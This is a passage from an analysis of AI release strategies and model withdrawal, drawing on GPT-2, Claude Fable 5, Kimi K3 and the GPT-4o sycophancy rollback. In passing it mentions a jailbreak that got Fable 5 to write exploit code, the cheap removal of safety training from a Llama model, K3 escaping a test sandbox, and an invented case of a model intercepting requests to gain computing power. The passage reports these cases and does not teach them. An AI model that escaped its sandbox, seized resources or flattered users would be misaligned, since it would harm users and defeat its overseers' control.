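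Defenders are usually slower than attackers, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Preparation can make defenders the faster side. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work on their own copy of GLM-5.2. They had the chips and skills to switch models at short notice, which a small water utility probably wouldn't have.

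An assessor should therefore describe each actor before giving it a rate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Money and infrastructure largely determine whether an actor can distil a model or only download one. The time horizon determines whether a delay would help. A six-month delay could ruin a fraud that depends on a single election, but a state weapons programme could wait.

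### Inputs that nobody has measured

The benchmark lags don't reveal the acquisition rates of adversaries or defenders. Commey lists six inputs to his model that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders take, at what cost, and whether they can use it legally;
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into working protection;
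- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra defensive work wider access produces, and whether a capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection;
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive records on their own systems.

Commey also tested how much his conclusions depend on guesses about such things. He varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations and found which of four release policies did best in each. Keeping the model under the developer's control did best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent with narrower ranges for the inputs and rose to 32 per cent with wider ones, so these figures reflect the chosen ranges more than they reflect the world.

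The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the result more than how quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes. Control came out ahead 38 per cent of the time when there was a lot of opportunistic misuse and only 2.5 per cent when there was little. It came out ahead 25 per cent of the time when sophisticated adversaries found substitutes slowly and 13 per cent when they found them quickly. The number of opportunists and the harm they do may therefore deserve more of an assessor's time than the speed of foreign laboratories, although most published estimates are about that speed.

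Alder's example is also sensitive to its inputs:

| Total rate per year | Mean wait | Chance of a substitute after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 22% |
| 2 | 6 months | 39% |
| 4 | 3 months | 63% |

Nobody has measured these rates, so the total could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, and Alder should consider all three rows when it decides. If withdrawal is worthwhile even at a rate of 4, Alder doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the answer changes between rows, Alder should first refine its estimate of the largest rate in the total, because that one affects the result most. Leaving out theft would lengthen the mean wait only from 6 to 6.3 months, while leaving out open releases would lengthen it to 10.

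The estimate also goes out of date. Commey recommends reviewing a release decision when someone publishes new weights abroad, when the cost of running models falls sharply, when users start removing safeguards, or when defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. A company considering a withdrawal should check for new open releases every week, because one of them could suddenly remove most of the benefit of withdrawing.

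## Comparing API access, staged release and open weights

Substitutes limit how long a withdrawal matters, but the form of release determines how much a developer can take back. The table grades what remains after a withdrawal under each form of release, for each of the five routes. The staged release column assumes that early users reach the model through an API and that the developer stops before publishing the weights.

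| Route | API access | Staged release, stopped while the weights are private | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Reversible: the public never gets a copy | Reversible: the developer can cancel the last step | Practically impossible: strangers hold copies |
| Stolen weights | Reversible at a high cost, and only until the thief shares the copy | The same, though fewer sites hold the weights early on | Practically impossible, but nobody needs to steal a public model |
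| Training on outputs | Practically impossible for answers already collected; closing the API stops further collection | The same, though a small group of known users gives rivals fewer answers | Practically impossible: rivals can produce answers on their own machines indefinitely |
| Demonstration to rivals | Practically impossible: rivals have seen the results | Practically impossible from the first announcement | Practically impossible: rivals can also study the model from the inside |
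| Dependence | Reversible at a high cost: all customers lose the model at once | Reversible early on, at a cost that grows with each step | Reversible: customers can keep their copies or change hosts |

API access therefore keeps the weights recallable, unless somebody has stolen them, but a withdrawal doesn't undo distillation, demonstration or dependence.

Dependence is the only row in which open weights do better than API access. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a local copy stays the same version and needs no outside company, while a model behind an API can change without notice. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Moonshot couldn't cut off a company running Kimi K3 on its own machines, and customers of Moonshot's API could move to another host. Criminals with a copy of K3 are protected from interruption in the same way.

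An assessor should weigh the rows according to the risk. The first row matters most if the worry is that a model can write attacks on water pumps, but if the worry is that it flatters lonely people, the last row may matter more, as it did with GPT-4o.

### When a stage is useful

A staged release lets the developer stop between steps. This keeps the release reversible only if harm can appear during a step, somebody is watching for it, and the developer has decided beforehand what would lead it to halt the release.

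The chance of seeing a harm depends first on how much people use the model. If a fault affects one session in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 sessions has a 10 per cent chance of producing it at least once, while a trial of 300,000 has a 95 per cent chance. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that stages have no standard length, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

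A staged release may not reveal any deliberate misuse, because developers usually give access first to people they trust, so testers have to simulate it. While the model is hosted, testers also see it with its safeguards on, but anyone can remove those once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the form of release changes. OpenAI did something similar before it published gpt-oss in 2025 by testing how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning.

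Reviewers may also miss a fault when it appears. If Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, runs 300,000 sessions but its reviewers recognise the fault only half the time, the chance of catching it falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Outside auditors can help, but they may soften their findings if the developer controls their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets into the early steps, so that nobody fears losing access after an unflattering report.

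The company needs to write down its stop conditions before the first step, because by the last one customers are waiting and it may have announced a date. Alder could decide to keep its weights private if testers who have removed the safeguards get one working attack on any of five named pumps. It should also choose who makes that decision, preferably someone outside the sales department. It should decide what happens if the tests aren't finished in time, and the safe default is to keep the weights private.

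A leak can end a stage early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known staged release. GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI trained four sizes of the model and published the smallest first (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

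| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the published model |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the full weights. OpenAI used the time for research, giving four universities and research centres access to the larger versions under contracts that required a progress report every four weeks. One group studied how extremists might use the model, another studied how well people resist machine-written disinformation, and the other two worked on biases and on detecting generated text. In May OpenAI also published samples from all four sizes, including the two it was still holding back, so that others could build detectors.

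OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who understood little about machine learning. That discussion had died down by mid-May. The staff found no large-scale misuse, but warned that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

Outsiders were rebuilding the model at the same time. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version, two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

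By November OpenAI had concluded that withholding the largest model would no longer work. It had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated people could build the largest one themselves. It reported minimal evidence of misuse and several good uses, such as completing code and correcting grammar. It also thought that staged release mainly affects attackers with little or moderate skill.

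The staged release gave researchers time to study the models, but no stage could be undone. If OpenAI had stopped in August, it would have kept only the largest model private, and the Brown students had already published a comparable one. OpenAI admitted that before the announcement it didn't know how quickly others would catch up, and that it mostly failed to find out how far the replications had got. The lack of misuse is also hard to interpret, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

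### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic staged the release of its Mythos models by user group and kept all the weights private. On 7 April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, to eleven partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that defenders needed to act before such abilities spread. The company didn't plan to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to offer equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

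According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic expanded the programme in early June to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the first step. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a general release.

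Fable 5's classifiers redirect requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

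This stage was better than most. The early partners were defenders, so they couldn't show how criminals would behave, but the hired testers partly made up for that, and Anthropic could monitor the traffic. The weak part was the stop condition, because Anthropic judged for itself whether it had been met. In April it said that safeguards must reliably prevent misuse, and in June it decided that they did.

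The American government disagreed three days later. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. The government's order barring foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and Willison (2026), who was sending the model a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the shutdown did little to stop anyone from getting the exploit.

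As of 9 June, developers and governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify stopping a release. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily people could find it.

The model came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. The classifier does so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, other people's copies would have had neither the new classifier nor the original ones.

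The classifiers also preserved the defenders' head start when Fable 5 was released, because they kept most of the model's hacking ability from the public. If Anthropic was right to call GLM-5.3 similarly capable, that head start was over by 28 August, when Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, 143 days after the first Mythos step.

### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access to it on the same day, 16 July 2026 according to Commey, and published the weights eleven days later. This was nominally a staged release, and a more cautious one than those of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, whose developers published the weights on the day they announced the models.

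The hosted stage could reveal very little. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot still kept its planned release date for the weights. K3's escape from a test sandbox drew attention only in August, after the weights were out.

Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), a page for people waiting for Moonshot's K3, showed a countdown to 27 July. Moonshot may have had private conditions for cancelling, but a public countdown makes cancelling embarrassing. A developer that wants to be able to cancel should announce its conditions for publishing the weights without giving a date.

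Z.AI took 14 days with GLM-5.3, only three more than Moonshot's 11. But Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, write that the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If that is accurate, Z.AI's wait was much more useful than Moonshot's, because a bad result could have changed the release plan.

### The chance that defenders finish first

One common reason for staging is to let defenders protect themselves before attackers get the same ability. Commey gives a formula for the chance that this works:

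P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

- P is the chance that a defender with early access has working protection in place before an adversary gets a substitute and before the public release.
- μ (mu) is the defender's deployment rate per year. On average the defender needs 1/μ years to turn access into protection.
- λ is the adversary's acquisition rate, as in the previous section.
- τ (tau) is the length of the early-access window in years.

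The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the adversary if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the deadline.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window is one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − e<sup>−4.5</sup>, or 0.989, so P is 11 per cent. A longer window would barely raise P, which can't exceed one in nine even with no deadline.

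Now take the rates Commey assumes as his baseline, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, with a window of three months. Defenders need about five months on average and adversaries just over a year. The first factor is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the second is 1 − e<sup>−0.8625</sup>, or 0.578, so P is 42 per cent. In another 16 per cent of cases the adversary finishes first, and in the remaining 42 per cent neither has finished when the public release arrives. Here a longer window would help a lot:

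| Length of window | P when μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% |
| 3 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

Helping defenders work faster can raise P more than lengthening the window. If they deployed twice as fast, P for a three-month window would be 65 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the window were doubled instead. A developer could pay for engineers to write and test fixes, which would also delay the public release less than a longer window would.

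These percentages are probably too high because the formula leaves out leaks by early users and fixes that don't work. It also covers only one defender. If each of 40 water utilities has a 42 per cent chance of being protected when the window closes, on average about 17 will be protected and 23 will not. Commey recommends tying the end of the window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected. Unlike a fixed date, these milestones show the developer whether defenders are ready.

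### How much caution irreversibility justifies

A developer has a reason to delay an irreversible step if it will learn something by waiting. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its weights are dangerous in a way it hasn't noticed, and that three more months of hosted testing would reveal the danger 60 per cent of the time. The delay costs $30 million in lost benefits from open weights. Waiting gives Alder a 3 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, so it is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $1 billion. If the testing would reveal the danger only 6 per cent of the time, the disaster would have to cost more than $10 billion. If the testing would reveal nothing, Alder has no reason to wait and has to decide based on what it already knows.

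People who agree that publication is irreversible draw very different conclusions from it, and some of them have money at stake. Commey notes that restricting access protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that publishing weights can win a developer users and undercut a competitor while putting people the developer doesn't insure at risk.

Toh and Jain would leave small teaching models open and offer the most capable models only to vetted organisations, with independent bodies setting the tiers. Their best argument is that a developer tests one model, but people will also use its derivatives. Researchers removed the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. A good test result for the original therefore reveals little about the risks of releasing its weights.

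This position depends on whether every developer near the frontier would comply, because restraint by the others delays attackers only until one of them publishes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects an American ban to stop only law-abiding companies while bad actors abroad download the files. MacCarthy replies that a ban can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that going underground would make a model unattractive to ordinary users. Earlier takedowns put off casual users but only delayed determined ones, which partly supports both views. MacCarthy accepts that the real gap is facilities and developers outside American jurisdiction, and thinks closing it requires cooperation with China.

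*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. It notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others, so a single rule would be too strict for the smallest or too lax for the largest. Tse and colleagues propose three zones: full publication for models whose risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile changes, staged or restricted release for a middle group, and no release for models that cross a red line. They would also set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

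It is unclear whether anyone can show that open weights are safe when strangers will modify them. Filtering the training data gave good results for biology in small models, but the evidence that it works for hacking is much weaker. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Companies also lack a common standard, so one can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Applied honestly, this policy would keep many frontier models in the middle group for some time, until tests improve.

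*Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the Drupal software project, argues that publication should be allowed by default. To block a release, a government would need clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly large harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The essay's main reason is that other people can still prevent most harm after publication. For example, a company that builds a product with the model decides which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. The essay also argues that rules only the largest laboratories could satisfy would leave everyone else dependent on a few suppliers. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights.

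The essay grants that irreversibility is the best argument for restriction. As of July 2026 it had found no public evidence that an open model had crossed its threshold, but it expects one to do so eventually. It is unclear whether that evidence would appear before the model's weights were published. Because the essay puts the burden of proof on restriction, uncertain cases end in publication, which nobody can undo. That is reasonable if competent testers examine each frontier model before publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But MacCarthy reports that the American government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If a government requires clear evidence to block a release but doesn't arrange for anyone to collect it, it will almost never block one, however dangerous the model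 is.

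## Withdrawing a model: the steps and what each recovers

A developer that wants to withdraw a model has to make most of the important choices before anything goes wrong. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues adapted an American government guide to computer security incidents into a procedure for withdrawing models. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. In practice, execution involves three steps, because a company first decides to act, then usually restricts the model, and only sometimes shuts it down. The full six steps are therefore to prepare, detect, decide, restrict, shut down and recover.

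### From preparation to recovery

During preparation, the developer writes down a trigger and a response for each danger it fears. In one example from the plan, the danger is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design, and the trigger is clear evidence that somebody has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers, and moves everybody else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

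The developer should also check its contracts. A promise of 99.9 per cent uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so a company that withdrew a dangerous model would be under pressure to restart it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want such promises to exclude emergencies and developers to work out refunds in advance.

To detect faults, a developer can repeat its tests on the live model, scan requests and answers automatically, and collect reports from users, journalists and outside researchers. Setting an automatic alarm is hard. In an invented emergency from the plan, a model begins giving unrelated answers to 15 per cent of requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once users mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. People read only a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go straight into other software. If the 3 per cent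 is calculated from all answers, including those nobody reads, users can mark at most 1.5 per cent in the first hour, and the limit won't take effect until the share of bad answers has doubled.

Someone who is awake must also have the authority to act. In the same scenario, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night team follows a written plan and shuts the model down. The plan mentions Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to pause production, but it doesn't recommend how to divide authority. It can be reasonable to require more people to approve a restart than a shutdown. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume a COVID-19 vaccine trial it had paused.

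After restricting the model or shutting it down, the developer has to find and remove the cause, get outsiders to test the repair, and work out why its earlier tests missed the fault. This is worth doing even if some of the harm can't be undone. Although banning a user who has circulated a pathogen design doesn't recover the design, removing the model's ability to help create such designs can prevent another.

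### Choosing how much to switch off

The measures available to a host range from banning one account to turning everything off.

| Measure | What it recovers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Banning users | Stops a known offender within minutes | The offender's saved answers, and other people who know the same trick |
| Rate limits | Slows everybody, including offenders nobody has identified | Harms that need only a few answers |
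| Removing tools or capabilities | Ends harms that depend on, for example, web access or fine-tuning | Often the underlying ability, which users may reach another way |
| Returning to an earlier version | Restores behaviour that users and testers already know | Any fault that the earlier version shares |
| Full shutdown | Ends all use through the developer | Saved answers, models trained on them, stolen copies, what rivals have learned, and customers without a substitute |

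Which step to take depends on how much the developer knows about the problem. If it can identify the user responsible, a ban may be enough. If the problem began with an update, it can restore the previous version. A rate limit works against a disinformation campaign, which needs volume, but does little to stop someone who needs only one recipe. A developer that doesn't know the cause has good reason to shut down the whole model.

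Limiting access to approved customers can also fail. In the night-time emergency, the essential customers who kept their access still got unrelated answers, because the model was intercepting requests as a way to get more computing power. In another invented case from the plan, a company considered letting approved customers keep their access but decided against it, because the attackers could have broken into those customers' accounts.

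After a shutdown, the developer can also promise not to offer the model again until an independent reviewer agrees. Deleting every copy of the weights immediately would usually be a mistake, because staff need the model to find out what went wrong. They could keep one copy on an isolated machine, though some risk of theft would remain.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

An update to a hosted model is among the easiest releases to undo. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates for the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff then monitored usage and read feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was too agreeable, which included feeding people's anger and urging them to act on impulse.

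Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version overnight and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. About five days passed from the first rollout to the reversal.

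The fault came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. None of the tests before launch measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

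OpenAI could undo the update because it controlled the servers and still had the version its users had been using the week before. The update was only days old, and the company hadn't announced it in advance, so few firms can have built anything that depended on it. By contrast, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether that August, people had had 15 months to grow attached to it.

The reversal couldn't change conversations that had already happened. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had used the update and it had led one in 100,000 to do something rash, that would have been 5,000 people. OpenAI has published no estimate of the real number. It promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

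### The suspension of Fable 5

The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 forced a much harder withdrawal on the developer. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company therefore had to shut down both models, the most drastic step on the list, before it knew exactly what it was supposed to fix.

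The models came back in stages. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users then found even basic biology questions blocked.

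The classifier Anthropic added before the relaunch belongs in the middle of the table above. A targeted block like that might have been enough from the start if Anthropic and the government had agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since said it will begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and that it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

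Stopping before release takes far less work than withdrawing a model afterward. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had no public users, so OpenAI didn't have to move anyone to a different one.

### When the weights are public

O'Brien and colleagues limit their plan to hosted models because they consider its restrictions largely unenforceable on published models. None of the measures in the table above works on copies that other people hold. The developer can't monitor those copies either, so it may learn of a fault later than it would with a hosted model.

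The developer should still take these steps on any service it runs itself. Beyond that, it depends on other people's cooperation:

1. Warn those who can protect the target. If the model can attack water pumps, the pumps' makers and operators need the details first, in private. Software companies already do something similar when they tell affected firms about a flaw before announcing it to the public.
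2. Write to the companies that sell access to the model, which can switch it off for all their customers at once.
3. Ask download sites to remove the files and look out for new uploads, although earlier removals of this kind left plenty of copies in circulation.
4. Publish a warning that tells users which versions have the fault and what to turn off, without explaining how to exploit it.
5. Publish a corrected version, with test results so that users can judge whether it is worth the trouble of switching.
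6. Keep looking for misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and changes in the modified versions that people post publicly.

The steps partly conflict, because removing a popular model alerts everybody that something is wrong with it and may prompt a rush to download the remaining copies. If nobody seems to have found the fault yet, giving the pump makers a few days before the takedown is probably worth the delay. If attacks have already begun, waiting no longer keeps the fault secret, and the developer should take all the steps at once.

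Tse and colleagues write that when a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response must shift to the "ecosystem" of hosts, platforms and firms that build on it. They leave open who is responsible when somebody has modified the model for harmful purposes. Unless a regulator steps in, the original developer is the obvious choice to coordinate the response, since it knows the model best. It should have the hosts' emergency contacts before publishing.

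### Who can order a withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

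The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding instead. This process suits a dispute that lasts weeks better than an emergency. The power is only four months old, so there is little evidence of how quickly the Commission would use it. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

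The Act defines recall for AI systems, the products and services built on models, but not for the models themselves. Recalling a system means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. If the same definition applies to weights, a developer could probably carry out a lawful recall while thousands of copies kept running. It would have to take down its own files, write to the hosts and business users it knows of, and press other sites to remove their copies. It couldn't force strangers who had downloaded the weights to delete them, or verify the deletion if they agreed.

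European authorities can put more pressure on companies than on individuals. National authorities can order a firm to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, including one built on somebody else's published weights. Tse and colleagues also note that a company counts as a provider itself once it changes a model enough to alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could then deal with that company directly.

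The United States used a more general tool, export controls. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June order was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. It could cover foreign nationals inside the country because American rules can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export. The rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely, so they give the government little control over weights that a developer has already published.

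The government has also acted less formally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls that limited preview "government-mandated". A company that depends on officials' goodwill may see little difference between a request and a mandate. The Fable 5 dispute ended in negotiation, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

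China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop that output and correct the model, for example by retraining. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and can have foreign services blocked. Because these powers apply to services, regulators could use them to close Moonshot's own chatbot, but this would not affect copies of Kimi K3 in other countries.

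A government may not need an AI law to suspend access to a model. Italy relied on privacy rules for the 2023 order that got ChatGPT blocked. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, but because the Italian order came earlier, the June order was the first only to do so worldwide.

### A fault found on day 40

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, released its coding model 40 days ago and kept the weights private. It serves the model from its own data centre and through two cloud partners. An outside researcher sends Alder proof of a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on a common water pump.

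An analyst on duty repeats the attack within 20 minutes. Alder had agreed before the release that one working attack on any of five named pumps would be enough to act, so nobody has to debate whether to act. The security lead on duty can restrict the model without asking anyone.

| Time since the report | Who decides | What is off | What is still on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The security lead on duty | Alder's own API for the public; fine-tuning for everybody | The two cloud partners; 40 water utilities on an approved list |
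| 1 day | The chief executive | The cloud partners' service as well | The utilities, under close watch; an older model for other customers |
| 1 month | A committee that includes outside testers | The faulty version, for the public | The utilities, which need 120 days to move; the older model |

In the first hour, Alder also stops the automatic deletion of its logs. If it keeps logs for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its strongest models, it has already lost those from the first ten days. It can search the remaining logs for customers who have obtained attacks on pumps, and tell the manufacturers which pump models are at risk.

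Alder offers the older model only after checking that the same jailbreak doesn't work on it. In the earlier example, closing the service to everyone except the utilities cost $60.4 million in outages, nearly all of it at software firms without a tested fallback. If the older model is good enough for half of those firms, offering it reduces the cost to $30.4 million.

After a month, the software firms have had time to move off the model, and Alder's engineers may have a repair. The committee should let outside testers attack the repaired model before it decides whether to restore access, and retire the model if the attacks succeed. If the committee does restore access, the security lead should keep the power to shut it off again.

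Withdrawing the model doesn't recover anything that left Alder's servers in the first 40 days. A rival that collected 1,000 answers a day has 40,000 of them to train on. Any attack code that customers obtained still works until somebody fixes the pumps. Other developers have seen what the model can do, and Alder can't rule out a theft.

Some criminal groups will also have found another model. At the total acquisition rate of 2 a year from the earlier example, about 20 per cent have a substitute by day 40. If the rate then falls to 1.3 a year, that share rises to about 28 per cent a month later. The other 72 per cent have lost a model they would still be using if Alder had left it on, so withdrawing it on day 40 was well worth it.

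### Where the plan breaks down

Alder's timeline depends on preparation that many companies might skip. Without an agreed trigger, staff argue over the evidence while the model keeps running. OpenAI's testers had noticed something odd about GPT-4o before launch, but the company had no rule for how to respond. If a trigger is too sensitive, it causes frequent false alarms and people stop treating them as emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

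Essential users need a fallback and a place on the approved list before an emergency. Alder has 203,040 customers and couldn't sort them in an hour. Without a list, it would have to cut off the utilities along with everyone else, and the outage would cost $276.4 million. The fallback could be another frontier model, but O'Brien and colleagues also suggest ordinary software or human operators. They want contracts with safety-critical customers to require a backup plan.

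Turning off a model on the developer's own service may not turn it off at cloud partners, which are easy to overlook. During the Fable 5 suspension, Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models. It also told them to look for aliases, which are names that can point to a model without giving the exact version. A developer needs a list of every company that hosts its model, a contact at each who can be reached at night, and a contract that sets a deadline for switching off. If a partner holds the weights, the contract should also require the partner to delete them on request.

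A developer can't know whether these steps work until it has tried them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, said that preparation had helped the company cut through red tape when it had to repair its Bing chatbot in 2023. If criminal damage runs at $4 million a day, as assumed earlier, a security lead who can't be reached from Friday evening until Monday morning would cost Alder's neighbours $10 million. Alder could test its plan at little expense by calling its duty staff without warning one weekend, asking each cloud partner to switch off a test account, and timing the responses.
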